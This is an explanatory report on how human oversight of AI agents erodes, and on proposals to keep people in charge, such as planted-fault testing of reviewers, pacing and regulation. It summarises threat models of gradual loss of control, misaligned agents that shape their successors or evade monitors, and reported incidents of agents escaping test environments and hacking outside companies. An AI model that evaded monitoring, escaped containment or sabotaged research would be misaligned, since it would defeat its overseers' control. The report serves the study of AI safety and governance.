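Working without AI would restore people's real authority, but it would not necessarily improve their decisions. Alongside the coin-flip trial, the researchers recruited 11 analysts who chose to do the task without AI. According to 新智元, six of the 11 made serious errors, compared with three of the 50 who used AI. The 11 took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who used AI. They chose their own group, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways. Even so, an analyst can follow an agent on a close decision and still produce better work than they would have alone.

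People catch mistakes more easily when the mistakes are common. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in images resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If the same is true of reviewing AI agents' work, then as agents improve and make fewer mistakes, people will miss a larger share of them.

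It also matters which decisions people keep. People still make most of the planning decisions in coding sessions, but Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that Claude makes most of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Those decisions may affect more than details, since in the coin-flip trial, choices about how to do the analysis largely determined what the analysts recommended.

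Recording their own view before seeing the agent's could help people keep more control. The trial suggests that this would help only partly, since people who had already stated a view often dropped it, but the record would at least show that they had changed their minds. The agent could also argue for both sides. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) recommends telling agents to point out each choice and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently.

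Agents are also cheap enough to run that trying every option is practical. The four choices in the trial have only 16 combinations, and an agent could run them all and show the board how many reach the board's threshold. The analyst could then see that the answer depended on the choices without having to win an argument with the agent.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest further measures that do not rely on a reviewer's willpower. A company can save approvals for actions that need human judgement, rotate reviewers before they tire, and have them regularly do the work without AI. It can also make sure reviewers do not benefit from approving things, since every refusal makes it harder for an engineer with an output target to meet it. But people seem to dislike the designs that best reduce their over-reliance on AI, so a company that chooses its tools by user satisfaction might drop those designs.

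### Testing reviewers with planted faults

A company can test its reviewers by planting known faults in what they review. Airports do something similar by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Apollo Research's tests at Anthropic and OpenAI covered only automated reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting faults for human reviewers, and suggest that a missed fault could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

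A company can also use the results to estimate how many real faults get through. Suppose it plants 20 faults in a month and its reviewers catch 14, or 70%. If they also find seven real faults that month, there were probably about ten, and three got through. With only 20 planted faults, though, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%, so between one and eight real faults could have got through. If the company planted 200 and the reviewers caught 140, the range for the catch rate would narrow to between 63% and 76%.

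These figures are useful only if the planted faults resemble real ones. Reviewers who spot every misspelt variable may still miss a change that quietly disables a monitor. The company should therefore also plant some faults that a skilled person or another AI system has tried to conceal, and it has to count false alarms. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this testing is also workplace surveillance, which managers could later use to judge people's performance.

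A company can use planted faults to test the organisation as well as the reviewer. When a reviewer refuses a change shortly before a deadline, the company can record whether the work stops, how long it takes to stop, and whether a manager overrules the refusal. If reviewers spot nearly every planted fault but the changes still go ahead, better training for reviewers will not help.

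## Could many sensible handovers add up to a loss of control?

A handover can be sensible for one organisation and still weaken everyone's control, because it may be safe only while other organisations have not done the same. Suppose ten regional power companies each employ enough engineers to run their grid by hand in an emergency. One company has AI agents run its grid and lets its spare engineers go, knowing that it could borrow some from the other nine. The others then do the same, one by one, for the same reason. Once all ten have done so, none has spare engineers to lend, and a fault in software they all use could leave all ten regions without power.

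The first few companies made no mistake. The tenth could have protected everyone by keeping its engineers, but it would have had to pay for them by itself. Since 2019, researchers have published four well-known accounts of how decisions like these could lead people to lose control without anyone wanting that. They are easy to confuse but depend on different facts about AI and competition.

### Four ways it could happen

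The alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes two dangers in *What failure looks like* (2019). One arises because it is much easier to train an AI system to improve a number than to achieve what the number is meant to measure. A police force that told its AI to reduce reported crime might get fewer reports but just as much crime. People would notice and choose a better measure, and for a while this would work. But as AI systems ran more of the economy, people would need AI to tell them whether things were going well, and those systems would also be trained to improve numbers.

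Christiano also warns that training might produce some systems that seek influence. Such a system would behave well as long as good behaviour was the best way to gain more responsibility. A war or a large cyberattack might then disrupt many systems at once, and people could be unable to restore order without the systems that were failing them.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described a scenario called the "production web" in a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. Companies automate their management because automated managers are faster and cheaper, and companies that don't automate lose business. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other because people are too slow. Each tries to produce more, and together they form an economy that no person directs. By the time people see that it is using up things they need to live, such as farmland and clean water, they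 depend on it too heavily to shut it down. Stopping one company would achieve little because another would take over its customers.

Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that evolution could act on AI systems if the systems differ, new systems resemble old ones, and some kinds spread more than others. Suppose 1% of a company's agents finish more work because they skip slow safety checks. Managers copy these agents 1.5 times as often as the rest because of their output, without necessarily wanting agents that skip checks. After 12 rounds of copying, these agents make up more than half of the total, and after 24 rounds, more than 99%.

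This argument depends heavily on which traits people select for. If inspectors removed more than a third of the check-skipping agents in each round, those agents would die out. Farmers have bred animals for tameness for thousands of years, and customers who dropped disobedient AI would be doing something similar. Hendrycks instead expects competition between companies and between armies to favour deception and the pursuit of power. That is plausible where buyers can see an agent's results but not how it got them.

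*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them. A state that depends on people for taxes and soldiers has good reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. If AI did the work and the fighting, the state could neglect people with little harm to itself. The same could happen in the economy and in culture, and each change could speed up the others. For example, companies that no longer needed workers could use their profits to lobby for laws that suited them.

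This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. The owners could compete with one another while most people lost the ability to influence any of them. Better alignment would therefore do much less to prevent Kulveit's outcome than to prevent the others.

| Account | What must be true of AI systems | What must be true of competition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano, on measurement | They raise scores much better than they serve goals that are hard to measure | Organisations that pursue the scores grow faster than those that don't |
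| Christiano, on influence | Training sometimes produces systems that seek influence and hide it | Developers release systems before they can tell which ones do this |
| Critch | They can run companies and trade without people | Companies that keep people in charge lose business, and no rule binds all of them |
| Hendrycks | They vary, pass on their traits, and spread faster if they escape control | It affects which systems spread more than deliberate design does |
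| Kulveit | They can replace people in most work, including government and culture | Institutions that still rely on people fall behind |

Kulveit's account requires the most capable and most widely used AI. In 2026 people still do most of the world's work, so states and companies need them. Christiano's two dangers could appear much sooner and inside a single company, because AI agents already do most of the coding at some frontier developers, and those companies judge the agents largely by measurable results.

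### When a misaligned system helps build its successor

People could also lose control more directly, without slow changes in society. Pistillo and colleagues warn that if misaligned agents help to train and test their successors, they could create a "misalignment cycle", in which each generation inherits its predecessor's flaws and is more capable.

A misaligned agent with authority over research could do harm without interfering with a model's training. It could favour designs that are hard to monitor, or approve safety experiments that waste time. Pistillo and colleagues expect reviewers to find such choices harder to catch than bad code, because a poor research decision may look like an ordinary difference of opinion.

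The cycle continues only if a misaligned agent can affect its successor and the developer's checks keep failing. Suppose each new generation has a 5% chance of becoming misaligned without anyone noticing. If every later generation inherits the problem, the tenth has a 40% chance of being misaligned. If the developer has a 50% chance of finding and correcting an inherited problem in each generation, that chance falls to about 9%. A developer can therefore survive some failures if its checks do not depend on the agents being checked. If it relies on the current generation to test the next, one failure can disable the checks needed to correct it.

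### A model of whether oversight can keep up

In 2026 the AI research group EleutherAI published a mathematical model of this contest. It divides the AI labour used to build new AI into two pools. Cooperative labour produces successors that help people oversee and correct them. Uncooperative labour produces successors that are harder to oversee and that pass on the same tendency. The uncooperative share starts at 5%, and the model tracks how it changes as AI labour grows and the fixed amount of human labour matters less.

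Four processes change this share:

- Cooperative AI and people sometimes produce uncooperative AI by accident. EleutherAI calls this leakage, and it goes in only one direction.
- Uncooperative AI reproduces itself.
- Cooperative AI and people build monitoring, find misbehaviour and fix it.
- Uncooperative AI finds ways to evade monitoring, and AI also becomes harder to monitor simply because there is more of it doing more complicated things.

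The last two create feedback loops. More uncooperative labour means more evasion, so people catch less of it and more survives. More cooperative labour means better monitoring, which protects the cooperative pool. Once human labour is negligible, the amount of new uncooperative labour is

(1 − f) × (Lc + Ru)

Here c and u are the cooperative and uncooperative shares, L is the leakage rate, R is how well uncooperative AI reproduces compared with cooperative AI, and f is the fraction of misbehaviour that people and AI have found and fixed. EleutherAI sets L at 0.062 and R at 1, and estimates that f is about 28% today.

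With these values, the uncooperative share rises to about 25% and stays there. At that point, 75 of every 100 units of AI labour are cooperative, and they produce 4.65 uncooperative units by accident. The 25 uncooperative units reproduce themselves, bringing the uncooperative total to 29.65. Evasion has reduced f to about 19%, so fixes remove 5.6 units and leave about 24. Some of the removed work is thrown away, which shrinks total labour to about 96 units, so the uncooperative share is still about 25%.

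EleutherAI treats any share above 10% as high risk, but chose that line somewhat arbitrarily. In the model's equations, a share above 10% can fall again if monitoring improves enough. Only complete takeover is permanent, because if all AI labour became uncooperative and human labour no longer counted, nobody would be left to find or fix the problem. The model is least reliable near that point, since it leaves out emergency responses by people and attempts by uncooperative AI to attack the cooperative pool.

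In the model, AI labour overtakes human labour after about a year, but nothing special happens at that point. The share passes 10% roughly 1.4 years later. Both might happen sooner, because the model assumes that AI currently speeds up developers by only about 20%. METR's October estimate for Anthropic suggests a much larger effect, so the company may already be close to the point where AI contributes as much as people.

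### How much depends on the assumptions

Small changes to the assumptions reverse the model's main result. Any one of these would keep the uncooperative share below 10%:

- Leakage is about half the estimate.
- Uncooperative AI reproduces at least 30% less effectively than cooperative AI.
- Monitoring is about three times as effective, because it turns out to be easier or because companies spend more on it.
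- Companies fix known problems about six times as fast.

Fixing problems faster helps only up to a point, because people can't fix problems they haven't found. Even extremely fast fixing would only reduce the share to about 8%. A better starting point doesn't help in the long run, since the share drifts back to the same level.

In simulations that drew the uncertain values at random, 35% of paths stayed below 10%. This result depends on the ranges EleutherAI chose for those values, so it is not a forecast that people have a 35% chance of keeping control. When EleutherAI let leakage and reproduction vary over time, the figure fell to 20–29%.

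The most doubtful assumption is about what counts as uncooperative. The 5% starting share comes from tests in which Google's Gemini models sabotaged about 2% to 3% of simulated tasks, and from OpenAI's measurements of deception in ordinary use. EleutherAI doubles the observed rate of 2.5% because it assumes that monitoring catches half of all misbehaviour. But a model that lies about finishing a task does not usually make its successor lie. EleutherAI acknowledges this, and expects misbehaviour to become better at spreading itself. The alarming result depends on that change, which has not yet happened. If only a tenth of misbehaviour ever spreads itself, the uncooperative share ends up at about 1.5%.

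The model could also be too optimistic, because it keeps leakage constant although alignment may get harder as AI pursues more ambitious goals. EleutherAI raised leakage to 0.9 to represent the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a powerful model turns against its developers. Keeping the uncooperative share near 10% then required a 30-fold improvement in both monitoring and the speed of fixing.

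In the model, observed misbehaviour is a useful warning, but its absence can't prove that things are going well. Of the simulated paths where the observed rate is no higher than today's when AI labour equals human labour, 60% end well, compared with 29% of those where it is higher. But for every path that ends well, there is one that ends badly with an observed rate that always stays within two percentage points of the good path's. A sudden failure is easier to see than a slow one, because new uncooperative AI needs time to develop ways of hiding.

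Under the model, newer tests should find more misbehaviour in the same older AI system, and scores in Anthropic's published model reports have tended to rise in this way. That fits the idea that current tests miss a lot, but it doesn't show that misbehaviour spreads from one generation of AI systems to the next, which is the most important part of the model.

### Why it may get harder to go back

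People could in principle reverse any handover they came to regret, but three things can make this more expensive every year.

The first is lost skill. Suppose a power company once had 100 engineers who could run its grid by hand and now has ten. If each can train two new people every three years, the company will have 30 after three years and 90 after six. If it has no such engineers left, it has to find teachers elsewhere, and other companies may have let theirs go too. AI could do some of the teaching, but that is of little help if the company wants the engineers because it no longer trusts the AI.

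Services also come to depend on each other. A shop whose AI orders stock can go back to phoning its suppliers only if people there still answer the phone. In the production web, nearly every company is in this position, so if just one returned to human management, it would mostly cut itself off from the rest. The companies would all have to go back together, while still supplying people with food and electricity.

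Finally, some people gain from continuing. An automated service might earn its owners an extra $50 million a year while creating risks that cost the public $100 million a year. If ten million people share that cost equally, each loses $10 a year. The public loses more than the owners gain, but the owners have much more reason to hire lobbyists than someone who loses $10.

These difficulties are easy to exaggerate, because people have options between continuing and switching everything off. A government could forbid upgrades but let existing systems keep running, which would interrupt no services and give people time to rebuild skills. It could also take back the most dangerous permissions first. These measures would work well against a gradual loss of control, but would help less if the systems already running were misaligned.

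### Would aligned AI correct the drift?

AI systems that really served people could warn them that they were losing control and help them regain it. Christiano made a similar objection to Critch's story, arguing that AI managers that did what their shareholders wanted would not run the economy in a way that killed the shareholders. His related "strategy-stealing assumption" (2019) is that an aligned AI can copy, on people's behalf, anything a misaligned AI with similar resources can do to gain influence.

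This objection is strong against stories in which everyone is taken by surprise, but weaker when people can see the problem and still have no reason to act alone. An honest AI adviser might tell the tenth power company that the region would be safer if the company kept its engineers, but that keeping them would lose it money. In the models of racing developers, too, better advice would not always change what each developer does. AI advisers could help rivals negotiate and check each other's promises, which might matter more than warnings. But an adviser that served one company faithfully might help it avoid a rule that protected everyone.

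EleutherAI's model already includes cooperative AI that does much of the monitoring, and its central result is still high risk. That doesn't refute the objection, because the result depends on the uncertain leakage rate, but it does show that AI assistance has to improve faster than the problem grows. People also have to know which systems are aligned, and today's tests cannot reliably identify them.

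### Would owners and voters keep their power?

AI does not change shareholders' right to replace a company's managers or voters' right to replace a government. Governments could also tax automated companies and share the money, so people who lose their jobs might still keep their income and their vote.

Kulveit and his co-authors reply that legal rights last partly because those in power need people to cooperate. They compare a heavily automated state to one that lives on oil revenue and so depends less on taxing its citizens. Such governments have often been less responsive to their citizens. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government depends less on its taxpayers. Retired people also keep their votes and pensions although employers no longer need their work. But they live among workers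 whom the state needs, so their case is only partial evidence about a society where hardly anyone works.

A right is also less useful to people who cannot judge how to use it. Shareholders who learned about their company only from its AI managers would be much like a reviewer who approves plans without studying them. They could still vote to dismiss the managers, but they might never learn of a reason to.

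### Does past automation show that people stay in charge?

Tractors replaced most farm workers in rich countries, and computers replaced rooms full of clerks, but people didn't lose control of farms or offices. Each time, people moved to work that machines couldn't do, and somebody still had to decide what the machines were for.

The precedent applies only as far as AI resembles those machines. A tractor could not manage the farm or design a better tractor. AI agents already do much of the work of building AI, and developers want them to do more of the supervising, which is the work people would otherwise move into. History is a good guide as long as people remain better at some valuable part of the work. They still are at Anthropic, where researchers make better choices than Claude in many cases.

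People have also regained control of automated systems after losing it. In May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9% and mostly recovered within minutes, as trading programs responded to one another faster than people could. Regulators then made exchanges pause trading in any share whose price moved too sharply. This worked because the failure was obvious and a pause in trading did little harm. A gradual loss of control over services that people need every day would be harder to notice, and those services would be harder to pause.

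### How 272 experts rated the loss of human agency

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI, including this one. They ran three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. The experts rated severity only for the risks they knew well, and 127 of them claimed expertise in "loss of human agency and autonomy".

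The experts did not place loss of human agency among the five most severe risks. Their average estimate of the chance that it would cause a catastrophe by 2030 was between 5% and 10%, assuming that governments and companies made practical, affordable efforts to reduce the risk. They were somewhat more worried about AI concentrating power in the hands of a few people, for which their average estimate was 11%.

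These figures do not measure the chance of a permanent loss of control. The study's definition of lost agency includes feeling powerless or losing mental abilities, as well as handing key decisions to AI. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or the collapse of democracy worldwide, but $100 billion in financial losses would also count, and a society could recover from that. The five-year limit excludes most of the slow change that Kulveit describes. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their scale may suit sudden harms better than gradual ones, which could make this risk look too small. The figures could also be too high, because people who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may be more worried than other experts, and specialists often give higher odds of extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do.

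The written comments give more detail on gradual loss of control than the ratings do. One expert put the chance of catastrophe at 10% without new safeguards and still 5% with them, because cheap measures seldom address gradual disempowerment. Another feared that society would depend so heavily on millions of interacting agents that people could not "just turn it off" to find out what was wrong. The same expert thought the best chance of avoiding the worst outcomes might come within the next five years, while the problem still looked minor. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which summarises the study, adds that safeguards built into AI models may do little to reduce risks from competition or from replacing human labour.

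## What would make it pay to keep humans in charge?

A developer is more likely to keep human oversight if keeping it has few drawbacks or dropping it has serious consequences for the developer. In 2026 several developers held back without any assurance that their rivals would do the same, testing how much restraint would hurt them.

### Developers that held back alone

In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview instead of selling it to everyone. According to Axios, the model had taught itself to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In its first weeks it found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important systems, and Anthropic says people struggled to patch them fast enough.

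By limiting the release, Anthropic gave up revenue from other customers. But its own researchers kept using the model, which they credited in March with making them about four times as productive. So Anthropic slowed its customers more than itself, and its staff saw no more of what their agents did than before. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 that summer, but the government had asked it to, so this is weak evidence that it was following Anthropic's example.

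In July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Sam Altman said this forced OpenAI to pause model training. Almost any company would stop to investigate after such a discovery, so the pause is stronger evidence of alarm than of a willingness to fall behind. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet. According to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Altman put off selling shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, so the delay did not mean going without money.

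The Chinese developer Moonshot made a different kind of sacrifice when it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Anyone can download the model and strip out its safeguards, so leaving dangerous material out of training is one of the few precautions that might last. Moonshot seems to have lost little by doing this, since by December the model led all downloadable models on one independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). But the removal may not have made the model much safer, since the previous version had scored only 33% on the hacking test.

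Anthropic gave up more on 30 November, when it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities to safety and security, in addition to dozens it had already moved (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and a six-week delay would erase nearly half of a three-month lead.

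Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of the pause, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before, so some of the rise may have been a recovery. The rise is evidence that investors do not always punish a short delay, but one morning's trading cannot show whether they would tolerate a long one.

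### What a 14-day wait achieves

Anthropic also adopted a policy of waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) presents the difference as a sign of the pressure on Anthropic to keep pace.

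The company can keep using its older model during the wait, so it loses only the extra research the new model would have done. For a company that trains a new model every 90 days, the table shows the research lost, in days of work at the new model's speed.

| Waiting period | New model makes research 20% faster | New model makes research twice as fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | 2.3 days lost | 7 days lost |
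| 60 days | 10 days lost | 30 days lost |
| 90 days | 15 days lost | 45 days lost |

Developers therefore lose little by waiting when models improve slowly and much more when they improve quickly, which is when people most need time. A waiting period also limits how often a model can help build a better one, to at most 26 times a year with a 14-day wait and four times with a 90-day wait. A 14-day wait would hardly affect research at today's pace, but it would slow research if AI began producing a better successor every few days.

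The rule has gaps. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, and the new model can still do safety and security research, some of which may also make models more capable. The rule doesn't require people to read more of the agents' work while they wait. Anthropic calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments, so a rival has little reason to rely on them.

OpenAI did not match the waiting period. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each new capability threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, calls this a fancy way of "saying there are no limits". That seems slightly unfair, because requiring sufficient safeguards at each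 threshold is a limit. But the proposal has no government role or enforcement, so each developer could decide for itself when its safeguards were sufficient.

### Proposals to slow down together

In June, Anthropic called for the world to make a verified slowdown or pause possible. It wrote that several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic left these questions open, and they would probably be the hardest to agree on.

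The petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) followed in July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-ins. It warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. It asks only that the American government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. It doesn't call for a slowdown itself, though people often describe it that way, and it doesn't specify the tools or who would decide to use them.

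This vagueness made it easier for people with different views to sign. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, counted 1,324 names. In a personal comment, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. Such common knowledge could matter a great deal in a trust dilemma, where each side holds back only if it expects the others to. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing these mechanisms before the government got involved.

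The petition is weaker evidence of a staff revolt than its long list of signatures suggests. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Altman said OpenAI helped shape the wording, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition as companies. Meta's chief scientist had signed it, but Mark Zuckerberg objected on the day of the endorsements, saying that preaching AI doom and centralising regulation was itself more dangerous, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026).

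In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive explains what developers would do with the extra time. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have plenty to study. He believes that spending even an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

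He proposed three steps. Each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, the one step it could take alone.

His November essay turns the plan into an outline for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, describes what it would require of companies at or near the frontier:

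- They would assess the risks of a frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, as well as when they release it.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models and could block a training run as well as a release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as supervisors do in banks.
- A new model that was significantly more capable could not help improve its successors until a waiting period had passed.
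- An agency could stop companies from training or deploying models that reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security.

Unlike the June executive order, a law like this could affect how companies hand over internal work and decisions to AI. But Amodei's outline doesn't require a person to keep any particular job or decision, so a developer could satisfy it with excellent automated monitoring and very little human review.

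### Which incentives the tools would change

Embedded evaluators would mainly reduce a developer's fear that its rivals are cheating. With access to a rival's records, they could tell whether it had kept to a waiting period. To restrain a developer that wanted to race anyway, someone would also need the power to punish it for violations the evaluators found.

Banking is an encouraging but imperfect precedent. American bank examiners work for public agencies and have legal powers, while a company that invites an evaluator in can usually ask it to leave. Even legal powers may not be enough. Examiners found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, but the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors had not pushed hard enough to get the bank to fix them.

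Reporting rules would keep companies from being penalized for openness. Anthropic publishes how few flagged transcripts its staff read, so critics can cite the number against it, while a competitor that reads none and publishes nothing avoids the criticism. If every frontier developer had to report the same figures, customers and regulators could compare them, and a company could gain by having better oversight than its rivals. The figures would have to measure how well reviewers perform, such as how many planted faults they catch, because a company could easily raise the number of transcripts people open without having anyone read them properly.

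Reports could also expose internal disputes. According to Basu, The New York Times reported in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If those warnings had gone to a regulator at the time, ignoring them would have been riskier.

Liability makes developers pay for harm that the public would otherwise bear. Parekh reports that Amodei wants companies to remain liable even when they have followed the rules. This would give companies a reason to fix dangers the rules don't cover. For harms too large for a company to pay for, regulators would need to act before anything goes wrong, by penalising companies that lack human checks.

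Binding limits would help a developer that wants to be careful by holding its rivals to the same rule. They can also make safety work profitable. If a regulator is holding up a model that would earn $100 million a week, safety work that gets it approved a month sooner is worth more than $400 million to the developer. In September Amodei suggested limiting either the computing power used for capabilities research or the capabilities of models without adequate safeguards. He now prefers to limit capabilities, because this rewards companies for making models safer instead of only slowing development.

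A regulator could apply the same idea to human oversight by letting a company run more agents only after its reviewers had passed a test of finding hidden faults. Better review would let the company grow faster, so managers would have less reason to see reviewers as an obstacle. But the company would have a strong incentive to learn what was on the test, so outsiders would need to design the faults and keep changing them.

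### Secret training, competition law and hidden evidence

Anthropic warned in June that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. AI chips and data centres have many ordinary uses, and a developer that secretly continued while others paused could take the lead. Countries have built inspection systems for other dangerous technologies, including the missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but Anthropic points out that these systems took decades to build.

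Inspections don't need to be perfect if cheating takes a long time. If inspectors had a 30% chance each month of noticing a secret training run, they would catch a six-month run about 88% of the time, but a one-month run only 30% of the time. As developers learn to train models faster and with fewer chips, the same inspectors will catch fewer secret runs. A waiting period may be even harder to check from outside, since a company can break it without building or buying anything. Evaluators inside the company could check it if they had access to all the records of which model each team had used.

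Competition law makes it harder for companies to agree on how fast to develop AI. American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, because such agreements usually hurt customers. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. A government could impose the limit itself, or Congress could exempt a safety agreement from the law. Sharing safety methods carries less legal risk for companies but does much less to reduce the pressure to race.

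Evaluators also have to prove their claims without revealing trade secrets. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so a rival deciding whether to slow down would have had to trust METR's judgement. Narrow claims are easier to prove without revealing secrets. For example, an evaluator can report, without explaining how a company's new model works, that the company did not use it for capabilities research for 14 days. Showing that the company's safety work was adequate is much harder, because readers would need to see the evidence to judge for themselves.

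An agreement with China would face all these problems and much suspicion. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that China has called pacing a "Cold War tactic". Amodei's plan combines cooperation with strict controls on chip exports. Trump has also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). But Amodei credits the White House with steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is much weaker than inspections, but it could keep one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack.

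### The rules in December 2026

Companies have made several promises about oversight, but few of them carry a penalty.

| Rules | Who is bound | What they require | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, voluntarily | Internal controls, internal checks, outside audits and board oversight | None |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Six countries and ten companies, voluntarily | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | None |
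| European Union AI Act | Companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU | Documentation for all models, and risk assessment and incident reporting for the most capable | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and restrictions on sales |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Published safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation |
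| Proposed federal laws | Nobody yet | Still under discussion | None yet |

The White House accord covers more of a company's internal work than its short text might suggest. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and after release, and that an internal team, an outside auditor and a committee of independent directors should all check that the controls work. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies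 instead of regulating them.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the companies that signed the Paris Call in November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Because the document sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and some rivals have not signed it, a careful developer that signs gets no assurance that its competitors will also be careful.

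The European Union has the strongest penalties. Since August, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their suppliers. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that their agents hacked outside systems, and the Commission plans to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Reuters. Some lawyers think the EU's AI Act doesn't cover the tests in which the hacks occurred, because it exempts research, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If they are right, the exemption could also cover much of the internal research where handoff has gone furthest.

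California's law has much weaker penalties but deals with internal use directly. Large frontier developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks. The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so a developer that learned to train an equally dangerous model with much less could fall outside the law.

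The size of a fine strongly affects whether it deters a company. A $1 million fine would barely affect the invented company that makes a net gain of $150 million a year by dropping a check. If that company had Anthropic's current revenue, a fine of 3% of revenue would be about $2 billion, and dropping the check would lose money on average if regulators had more than a 7.5% chance of catching it. But the fine applies only if the law requires that particular check, and neither law specifies how much of the agents' work people must read.

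Congress has passed no comparable law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, says American AI legislation is largely stalled, but that this could change when Democrats take control of both houses in January. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a broad bill. It would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto, and he has dismissed calls for regulation.

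A mild federal law could also weaken oversight if it replaced stronger state laws. Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states can go further. Trump signed an order in 2025 to curtail state AI laws, but states have kept passing them.

### Objections to pacing

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition worsens the risks, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and was preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Even if Amodei's concern is sincere, a company in that position has a lot to gain from choosing when and how much everyone slows down.

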